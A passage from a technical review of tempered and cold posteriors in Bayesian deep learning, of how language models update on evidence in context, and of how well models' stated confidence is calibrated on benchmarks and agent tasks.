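Noci and colleagues tested this by shrinking the dataset. Halving the number of examples halves the log-likelihood but leaves the log-prior unchanged, so a bad prior should do more damage. Without augmentation, the full SVHN dataset showed no cold posterior effect, but random subsets did, and the effect grew as the subsets shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. The effect also appeared with small subsets of MNIST and the film reviews. The curation explanation does not predict this pattern, because the labels in the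 subsets had been checked just as carefully as those in the full dataset.

Noci and colleagues consider this a strong indication that the prior is the cause, but a smaller dataset also makes any other miscounting of evidence matter more. In the normal model with an assumed variance of 1, a true variance of 1/4 and a flat prior, the forecast variance is 1 + 1/n. Extreme cooling removes the 1/n, which improves the forecasts noticeably with 10 observations but hardly at all with 1,000. So the benefit of cooling grows as the dataset shrinks, even though the prior is not the cause. Noci and colleagues also found almost no effect on subsets of CIFAR-10.

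A solvable model shows how a prior can stop learning altogether. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, study a system that learns to generate points on a high-dimensional sphere. A matrix of weights determines which points are likely, and the prior pulls the weights toward zero with strength γ. Let c be the strength of the main pattern in the training data. If γ is greater than c, the weights pick up the pattern only when

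η > γ / c²

With c = 1 and γ = 2, the ordinary posterior (η = 1) does not recover the pattern, but a posterior with η above 2 does. With a prior this strong, the generated points still show almost no trace of the pattern. Tulinski and colleagues conclude more generally that averaging over many such models can work better at an η other than 1, and report similar behavior in standard generative models.

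Experiments with better priors have had mixed results. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors that allow some very large weights reduced the effect in simple fully connected networks. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither those priors nor priors that link neighboring weights removed it in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, trained with data augmentation. They also note that Gaussian priors did about as well as several alternatives in the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and sampling methods, and cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's architecture.

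Noci and colleagues conclude that curation, augmentation and a stronger influence from the prior can each produce the effect alone, and that no simple fix should be expected to work in every case. In their appendix, Kapoor and colleagues accept that there are several causes but argue that all of them work by making the model misjudge label noise. Their argument is convincing for curation and augmentation. For priors it is partly a matter of definition, because any prior that keeps a network from fitting its labels can count as an assumption that the labels are noisy.

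### When misspecification leads to underfitting

A colder posterior does not always help when the model is false. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior *underfits*, meaning that some other posterior would have lower loss on both the training data and new data.

The proof, which Zhang gives in full, begins with the training loss, the average of the negative log-likelihood under the tempered posterior. They temper only the likelihood. As η rises, the training loss changes at the rate

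−(variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior)

A variance is never negative, so cooling never increases the training loss. In practice, cooling always reduces it, because the variance is zero only if the data have no influence on the posterior. If cooling also reduces the loss on new data, the colder posterior fits both the training data and new data better, and the ordinary posterior was underfitting.

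They also prove that a small change in η leaves the expected loss on new data unchanged exactly when updating on one more observation would, on average, leave the fit to the old data unchanged. By the same calculation, cooling helps if the update would on average improve that fit, and warming helps if it would worsen it.

The normal model with an assumed variance of 1 shows both cases. With 100 observations and a flat prior, uncertainty about the mean adds 0.5 to the total training loss. After one more observation from a process with variance s², the expected addition is

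0.5 × (100 + s²) / 101

This addition is less than 0.5 if s² is below 1, so cooling helps when the data are less noisy than the model assumes. If s² is 4, the addition rises to about 0.515 and warming helps. The model is false in both cases, but the cold posterior effect appears only when the model overstates the noise.

The theorem rules out the idea that cold posteriors work by preventing overfitting, at least in this sense. It does not identify what causes the underfitting, and because the training loss falls under cooling anyway, much of the conclusion follows from how Zhang and colleagues define underfitting. In their experiments, augmentation strengthened both the underfitting and the cold posterior effect, while larger networks underfit less and showed a weaker effect. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the opposite, an effect that grew with model size, so size alone does not predict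 how much cooling a network needs.

### Errors in approximating the posterior

Cooling can also help when the prior and likelihood are both correct but the computed posterior is not. *Mean-field variational inference* is commonly used to approximate the posterior by the closest distribution in which all the weights are independent. This approximation understates the uncertainty about the weights. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) that in linear regression it nevertheless makes forecasts too uncertain, on average, for inputs like the training data.

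Suppose a regression has two predictors that are either both 1 or both −1 in each of 100 training observations. The noise variance is 1, and each coefficient has a normal prior with variance 1. The data constrain the sum of the coefficients tightly but provide no information about their difference. The coefficients are therefore strongly correlated in the exact posterior, and the mean-field approximation cannot represent this correlation.

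| Predictors | Exact variance of the forecast mean | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (familiar) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 1 and −1 (unfamiliar) | 2 | 0.020 | 101 |

The mean-field variance is twice the correct value for the familiar input and about a hundredth of the correct value for the unfamiliar one. Cooling brings the familiar forecast closer to the exact posterior, but the unfamiliar one requires warming. Odgers and colleagues found both effects in their regressions. With ten identical predictors, the familiar forecast would have about ten times the correct variance, so the problem can be much worse in large models.

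This mean-field result cannot explain the original image experiments, which drew samples from the posterior instead. It also does not mean warmer posteriors are always better on unfamiliar inputs. Warming a mean-field approximation brings it closer to the exact posterior, which helps only if the exact posterior is good. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment with noisy handwritten digits, the ordinary posterior did badly and cooling helped.

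In wide neural networks the approximation can fail more severely, because its forecasts revert to the prior as the number of hidden units M grows. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how low the likelihood's temperature must be to prevent this in a network with one hidden layer and linear units. The temperature has to fall as 1/√M to recover the mean of the exact posterior's forecasts, but as 1/M to recover their variance. With 10,000 units, these temperatures are on the order of 1/100 and 1/10,000.

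No temperature schedule of the kind studied gives both the right variance and a mean that reflects the prior. At the higher temperature, the forecasts are as uncertain as they were before training. At the lower one, the variance can be right, but the mean is already the ordinary least-squares fit, with no influence from the prior. Several earlier papers had recommended temperatures on the order of 1/M.

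### Why some models need warming and others cooling

Statisticians who temper usually lower η, and neural network researchers usually raise it, but both can be correcting how much a model learns from each observation. The next table lists the errors that are simplest to correct this way.

| Error in the model | Weight it gives the evidence | η that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is 4 | 4 times too much | 1/4 |
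| Treats k exact copies of an observation as independent | k times too much | 1/k |
| Assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is 1/4 | a quarter of what it should be | 4 |
| Counts one label where S people agreed | 1/S of what it should be | about S |
| Divides a label among K unrelated versions of an image | 1/K of what it should be | K |

The regression by Grünwald and van Ommen, in which half the points had no noise, also fits this pattern. The model gave the noisy points about twice the weight they should have had, which fits the η of about 0.4 that SafeBayes chose. Image classification is usually the opposite case, with very clean labels and a model that allows for noise. Noci and colleagues suggest that priors also contribute. They think the prior in the regression favored simple curves, so giving it more weight helped, while the usual priors for neural networks may favor functions that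 are too complicated.

*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* notes that neural network researchers mostly look for the best forecasts, while statisticians who temper care more about calibrated uncertainty and robustness to false models. In the normal example, both the best forecasts and calibrated uncertainty require moving η in the same direction from 1, but by different amounts. If the true variance is 1/4, the interval for the mean has the right coverage at η = 4, but the forecasts keep improving very slightly as η rises further. If the true variance is 4, both require an η below 1, but the best forecasts require a far lower η than correct coverage does, as shown earlier.

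A value of η that works well is therefore a clue that the model gives evidence the wrong weight, but it does not show why. An η of 4 could mean that four people agreed on each label or that the noise variance is a quarter of what the model assumes. Lowering η as a precaution is not always safe either. If a model already gives each label a quarter of the weight it should, lowering η to 1/2 reduces that to an eighth. In the regression with two equal predictors, the temperature that corrects the forecasts for familiar inputs makes the approximation even more overconfident about unfamiliar ones.

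## Language model experiments: how strongly models weigh evidence

A language model can learn from examples or news reports in its prompt, changing its forecasts while its weights stay fixed. On simple tasks these changes can come close to Bayesian updating, but no single learning rate η describes them. Each further example of the same kind has less effect, and small models barely respond to evidence for an unfamiliar kind of rule. In one forecasting agent, an explicit update with η = 0.35 improved on the prior but did clearly worse than the model's own judgment.

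### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label. A language model will usually supply a sensible label, even if nobody trained it for this task. One explanation is that the model learned many patterns, or "concepts", during training, and that the examples act as evidence about which concept applies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the forecast of an output y after a prompt x as

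p(y | x) = sum over concepts c of p(y | c) × p(c | x)

This is a posterior predictive distribution whose hypotheses are concepts. The inference is implicit because nobody writes down a prior or a likelihood. In these studies, "belief" means a probability that researchers read from a model's output or internal activity.

When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses, researchers can test whether a model is Bayesian without knowing its prior. This is possible because Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster that always gives a sequence the same probability in any order forecasts exactly like a Bayesian with some prior.

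### Beliefs that should not drift

Suppose a reasoner with a flat prior over a coin's chance of heads has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. Their probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 66.7%. It would rise to 69.2% after another head and fall to 61.5% after a tail. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is again 66.7%. A Bayesian can expect new evidence to change their estimate, but the average change they expect is zero. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

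Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by giving a model some observations, having it generate many possible continuations, and checking whether the later values had the same average as the first. Their example is a drug trial in which a company asks a model to fill in the results of the last 50 patients. The forecast for patient 51 should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

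When given 50 coin tosses and asked to continue the sequence for 25 more, most models passed the test, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the continuations were 100 tosses long. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

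The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones, because small slips accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of slipping on each toss would slip at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. The models are also several generations old.

Awada (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepts that reordering the examples often changes a model's forecasts, and examines how much this worsens the average logarithmic score. The models' forecasts were closer to a Bayesian's than to the plug-in forecast, which uses only the best-fitting hypothesis. A model can thus be sensitive to the order of the examples and still forecast almost as well as a Bayesian would.

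Passing the test does not mean that a model weighs evidence correctly. Someone who always announces 50% passes, and so does a tempered reasoner in the coin example. With h heads in n tosses and a flat prior, the tempered probability of heads is

(ηh + 1) / (ηn + 2)

At η = 1/2 this equals (h + 2) / (n + 4), the same forecast an ordinary Bayesian would make with a prior that favours a fair coin somewhat more. Coin forecasts alone therefore cannot distinguish a low learning rate from a stronger prior.

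He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief, so a Bayesian should score about zero. With a score of 0.1, the predicted change per step is 6 points higher for a belief that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%.

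The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. Models tended to lean more strongly over time towards whatever they favoured at the start. Counting the same evidence twice, which amounts to doubling η, has this effect. A cautious opening statement could also produce it, but then the later beliefs should be more accurate, and on the forecasting questions larger scores went with worse Brier scores.

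### A learning rate that falls with each example

A researcher could estimate η directly by regressing the changes in a model's log odds on the log likelihood ratios that the model itself gives the evidence. The slope is the effective learning rate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a measure based on the correlation between the same two quantities. A model that made every update exactly a third of the proper size would have a perfect correlation, so the measure can show that updates are consistent with one another without showing that they are large enough.

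Falck and colleagues compared language models with tempered posteriors on coin tosses. A fixed η changes a posterior's width but not how fast it narrows as data accumulate. The spread of beliefs implied by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 narrowed more slowly than a Bayesian posterior would, so no fixed η fits them. GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a learning rate that falls as examples accumulate. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, whether various statements were something it would say. The prompt already contained up to 128 such questions, with answers typical of a particular persona, such as a narcissist. Every answer fits the persona, so for an ordinary Bayesian the log odds in favor of the persona would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. The fitted model multiplies this evidence by N^(−α), which gives

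log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and m is the amount of *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity to push it toward the persona. Steering works like a change in the prior, while examples work through the likelihood. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would have ten times the effect of one.

With a prior log odds of −5, γ = 0.5 and no steering, an ordinary Bayesian (α = 0) would need 10 examples to reach even odds. At α = 0.5, the number rises to 100. Steering that halves the initial deficit reduces it to 25, so modest steering and a modest number of added examples can together cause a sudden change in behavior.

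The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths held out of the fit, and 0.97 with the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than not. But the held-out cases came from the same personas and the same range of examples, so these results test only interpolation. The fit shows that the learning rate falls, but not whether it starts above or below 1, because γ combines the initial rate with the strength of one example.

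A falling rate may be sensible, because examples of one persona overlap and a reasoner who counts them as independent will become too confident. The coarsened posterior described earlier also discounts accumulating data, but it limits the total evidence, whereas N^(1−α) keeps growing if α is below 1.

Models can also discount old evidence, so the number of examples is not all that matters. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a list of 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300, then switched the mean to 700. A Bayesian who assumed one fixed normal distribution would estimate a mean of only 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model's forecasts instead moved quickly to the new mean. Their variance rose at the switch and took about 300 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to return to its correct value.

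Other researchers put the exponent on the prior. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a model's next-token probabilities as the likelihood of the context times each token's overall frequency raised to a power that varies from one input to the next. Like N^(−α), this exponent summarizes behavior that training produced rather than a setting someone chose. A fitted value below 1 does not show that increasing the exponent to 1 would improve the forecasts.

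### Tasks with a known posterior

To tell whether a model gives evidence too much or too little weight, a researcher needs to know the correct posterior, which usually requires an artificial task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, where the familiar hypotheses can all be false. The task has 16 ordered positions, each labelled 0 or 1, and 8% of observed labels are flipped at random. Under the familiar rules, the label is 1 at every position from some threshold upward. Under a richer set of rules, the label is 1 only within an interval, so it returns to 0 near the top.

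One experiment compared pairs of sequences. Each threshold rule explains both sequences in a pair equally well, but the anomalous labels fit an interval in only one of them. The experiment measured how far a model's forecasts differed between the two sequences, as a share of the difference for an exact Bayesian. With three anomalous positions, the share was between 9% and 43% for 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a Bayesian who gave interval rules a prior of only 0.5%, the share would have exceeded 80%.

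No choice of prior reproduced the models' responses. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with tempered reasoners, so a low learning rate might explain why the shift was small. It is less clear how a low learning rate would explain where the shift occurred, because the models also changed their forecasts at positions far below the anomalies, as if the threshold had moved. Their forecasts fit the wrong kind of hypothesis, as the coin reasoner's did at the start.

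The models' decisions responded to evidence even less than their forecasts did. Li and colleagues let the models pay for a predictor that included interval rules. When paying was the best choice, the models' forecasts had moved toward the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time, yet ten of the thirteen models never chose to pay. An η estimated from a model's forecasts may therefore be a poor measure of how evidence affects its actions.

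Larger models do better on simple problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. They also asked for decisions under stated costs. With no more than one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors when allowed to reason. With three or five features errors appeared, mostly because the reported probabilities were wrong. (Zero cost does not require an exact posterior, since a small error in a probability matters only if it changes a decision.)

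But the size of these errors depends on which answer is treated as correct. Sun and colleagues generated outcomes from the number of features present and did not state this rule in the prompt. When they instead computed the correct probability from which particular features were present, using the same tables, the measured errors shrank. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from a different but reasonable assumption about the data. Even an artificial task has a single correct posterior only if the prompt states the rule, or at least a prior over rules.

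### Training a model to update

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a user with fixed but hidden preferences chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each round, the assistant sees the choice and can update its beliefs about the user's preferences.

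One copy of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's actual choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. A copy without either kind of training agreed about one-third of the time, as expected from guessing. The Bayesian assistant is sometimes wrong about the user, especially early on, but its recommendations show what a model can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far.

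Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation from them. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the copy with Bayesian training, so that copy already used its beliefs nearly as well as possible. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. Most of the Bayesian-trained copy's remaining disagreement therefore came from the beliefs themselves, although the estimates may also have missed some of what the model had encoded.

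This kind of training can teach a model to update, but it does not supply hypotheses that the teacher lacks. In the flight task, the Bayesian assistant's hypotheses always include the user's true preferences. If the assistant's likelihood were false, a model that learned to copy the assistant would presumably copy its errors too.

### A forecasting agent with a tempered update

Researchers can also do the updating outside the model. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does this for the game of 20 Questions, because even GPT-4o often proposed answers that contradicted what it had already learned. No positive learning rate can explain that error, since zero likelihood raised to any positive power is still zero. The method discards contradictory answers and asks the question whose reply is expected to be most informative. It raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage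 points over simply prompting the model, though some of the gain came from better questions.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) applies an explicit tempered update to forecasts of real events. The main system is an agent that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, a language model rewrites a short record containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. Murphy tested the system on 400 question-date instances from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, all about events after the models' training data ended. Half came from prediction markets and half concerned data such as share prices.

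Murphy reports accuracy as a *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent scored 73.3, compared with 69.9 for a baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies. The model set the probabilities by its own judgment and did not always update them as a Bayesian would. In one run, it kept the probability at 65% for seven steps, then lowered it to 28% in the final submission after reconsidering evidence it already had.

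For comparison, Murphy replaced these judgments with Bayes' rule on a smaller sample of 80 questions, covering 154 outcomes. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. Call these ratings r₁ and r₀. The update is

new log odds = old log odds + η × log( (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5) )

The added 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from deciding the outcome on its own. The learning rate η reduces the weight of each search result because results overlap, as when several articles repeat one report. Suppose five results each receive ratings of 8 and 4. Starting from even odds, ordinary Bayes gives a probability of 96%, while η = 0.35 gives 75%.

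Murphy tried a range of learning rates and reported the best one for each way of obtaining the ratings:

| Source of the forecast | Best η | Brier Index | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone (market price or 50%) | – | 63.1 | 11.7 |
| Full search results, rated without context | 0.05 | 63.1 | 11.4 |
| Full results, rated with the query and all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 | 11.7 |
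| Summaries, rated with the query, earlier summaries and the agent's notes | 0.35 | 65.7 | 10.3 |
| The model's own judgment | – | 70.4 | 8.3 |

The best explicit update improved on the prior by only about a third as much as the model's own judgment did. In one version the best learning rate was zero, which means the ratings were useless. These results probably overstate how well tempering works, because Murphy chose each learning rate on the same 80 questions used to score it.

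Tempering could not close the gap because η multiplies the weight of every piece of evidence by the same number. This can correct for overcounting when each report is repeated about three times, but it cannot reverse a rating that points the wrong way or increase the weight of a decisive report relative to an irrelevant one. The ratings also came from a smaller model than the one used for the agent's main results, which may explain part of the difference.

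Murphy's 0.35 is a design choice that gave the best score with these ratings. It does not measure how strongly Gemini weighs evidence when it judges for itself, and a different way of rating the search results would need a different value. Nobody knows the correct posterior for questions like these, so Murphy could only compare the forecasts with what happened. The model may have scored better when judging for itself because it understood the evidence better that way, even if it updated less consistently.

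## Benchmarks: how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

A language model can report how likely its answer is to be right, but this report is generated text and need not match a posterior probability. The best models' reports are fairly well calibrated on short multiple-choice questions. On very hard exams and long agent tasks, models are right far less often than they report. Training a model to report better numbers or rescaling them afterward can help, but both methods work most reliably on cases like those used to fit them.

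### A number generated like any other text

A model asked for a probability generates "95" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, one piece of text at a time. Its training determines which numbers it tends to write, but ordinary training does not require those numbers to match how often such answers are right. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models to be self-consistent, treats stated confidence as the model's description of its own expected behavior, and that description can be wrong.

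If a model's stated confidence came from a posterior, rewording the request would not change it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this on 99 trivia questions with two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the probability that it was right, asked again in different words, and then asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. Rewording changed the reported confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

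The models' stated confidence was still informative. When they gave it along with the answer, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time. This figure is rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Such a model has no explicit prior or likelihood to temper, so an engineer who thinks it is overconfident can only change how it produces its stated confidence or adjust that number afterward.

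### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The prompt asked for one of four options and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. The first author wrote all the questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of them concern moving objects, a quarter are multi-step calculations, and a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

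Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, although all of them were right more than half the time. The comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because a random guesser is wrong three times in four, which makes its outcomes easy to forecast. A fairer baseline is the score a model would get by reporting its own average accuracy, a, for every question, which is a × (1 − a).

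| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always reporting average accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 19.8 |
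| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the guessing baseline suggests, and only the last three models in the table gained nothing from varying their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Opus 4.6's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained the most from varying confidence.

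Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test and by far the worst calibrated. Nearly all the confidence levels it reported were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at the highest setting (0.121). On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often.

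With 200 questions and a single human tester, small differences mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.012, six times the gap between its score and the human's. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that the reported numbers may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt's instruction about when to write 25.

### Harder questions and newer models

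The same two leading models had much higher calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale AI, which helps run the exam, computes calibration error from the models' stated confidence. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50 points, compared with 9 points on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46 points, compared with 7 on ConfidenceBench.

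The exam uses a different formula, which squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. This explains only part of the difference, because with the same bins, an average gap of 7 points can become at most 26 points under this formula.

Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, because a confident right answer then counts as a confident error. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this. Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were correct answers. Faulty keys in some subjects are still unlikely to explain a 46-point gap.

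Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on various reasoning tasks. They were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. It was underconfident on all four kinds of ConfidenceBench question, but its error of 46 points at 34% accuracy almost certainly means overconfidence.

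All these models now have stronger successors, and developers may report something other than calibration in the documents they publish with new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions from memory. It declined less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. These results are weak evidence about calibration, because a model that judged its own knowledge equally well but became more willing to answer when unsure would show the same change.

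### Long agent tasks

An agent that works through many steps has more chances to fail, and its stated confidence often doesn't reflect this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs.

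*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap in long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error had dropped from 46 to 34 points. The later confidence reports were still much too high to use as probabilities.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes such overconfidence to the agent having already committed to an action, which biases its self-report toward justifying that action. In a pilot study, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-gathering tools such as web search also systematically made agents overconfident. Search results are often unreliable, and the paper cites early evidence that agents trust them too readily.

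Inflated confidence scores can still help a user decide which work to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### An internal signal of correctness

A model's internal activity may contain better information about its chance of being right than the number it reports. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a signal in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, its *activations*, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar proceeded as follows:

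1. They had a model attempt each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers.
2. They fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the prompt, to predict that share before the model began to answer.
3. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence that the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem.
4. They compared the directions that the two sets of weights define.

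In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Random directions in a space this large are also almost at right angles, so the signals are close to unrelated. Comparing ten directions for each signal gave a similar result, with average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random directions.

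The relationship between confidence and accuracy was worse when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response. Miao and Ungar calculated the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these two differences rose to 0.26 in one layer. When it did both tasks, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence were also associated with lower accuracy.

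They then used steering to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, the first probe estimated the chance of a right answer, and they added enough of the confidence direction to the activations to make the average stated confidence match that estimate. On the MATH benchmark, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

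Miao and Ungar's evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to express it. The probe for accuracy explained at most 55% of the variation on new questions, and it learned which activity predicts success from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong. An engineer with labeled answers can therefore extract the information, but the model itself may have no way to use it. The final calibration test also used the same kind of mathematics question as the fitting. A confidence direction learned on MATH did raise and lower stated confidence on three other datasets, but this doesn't show that it can make confidence on those datasets better calibrated.

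### Training a model to report its chances

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model only for right answers, which gives it no reason to report accurate confidence. *Position* cites evidence that calibration can get worse after such training. A simple change is to make the reward depend on the reported probability p as well. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used

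reward = 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q × (2p − p²) + (1 − q) × (−p²) = 2pq − p²

The average reward is highest when the confidence the model reports, p, equals its true chance of being correct, q. If q = 0.6, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 95% gives 0.24. At p = q the average reward is q², so it also rises as the model answers correctly more often.

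The training cut calibration error from 38.3 to 4.9 points and barely changed accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always reporting 35.8% confidence would have scored 0.230, so the trained model did more than lower every stated confidence to its average accuracy. The share of its errors made with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Training can also bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without teaching it which answers to doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before any such training, three models reported a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "40" gets almost no chance to learn when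 40 is right. When the team trained Qwen3-8B with a reward like the one above, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On a harder mathematics test, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

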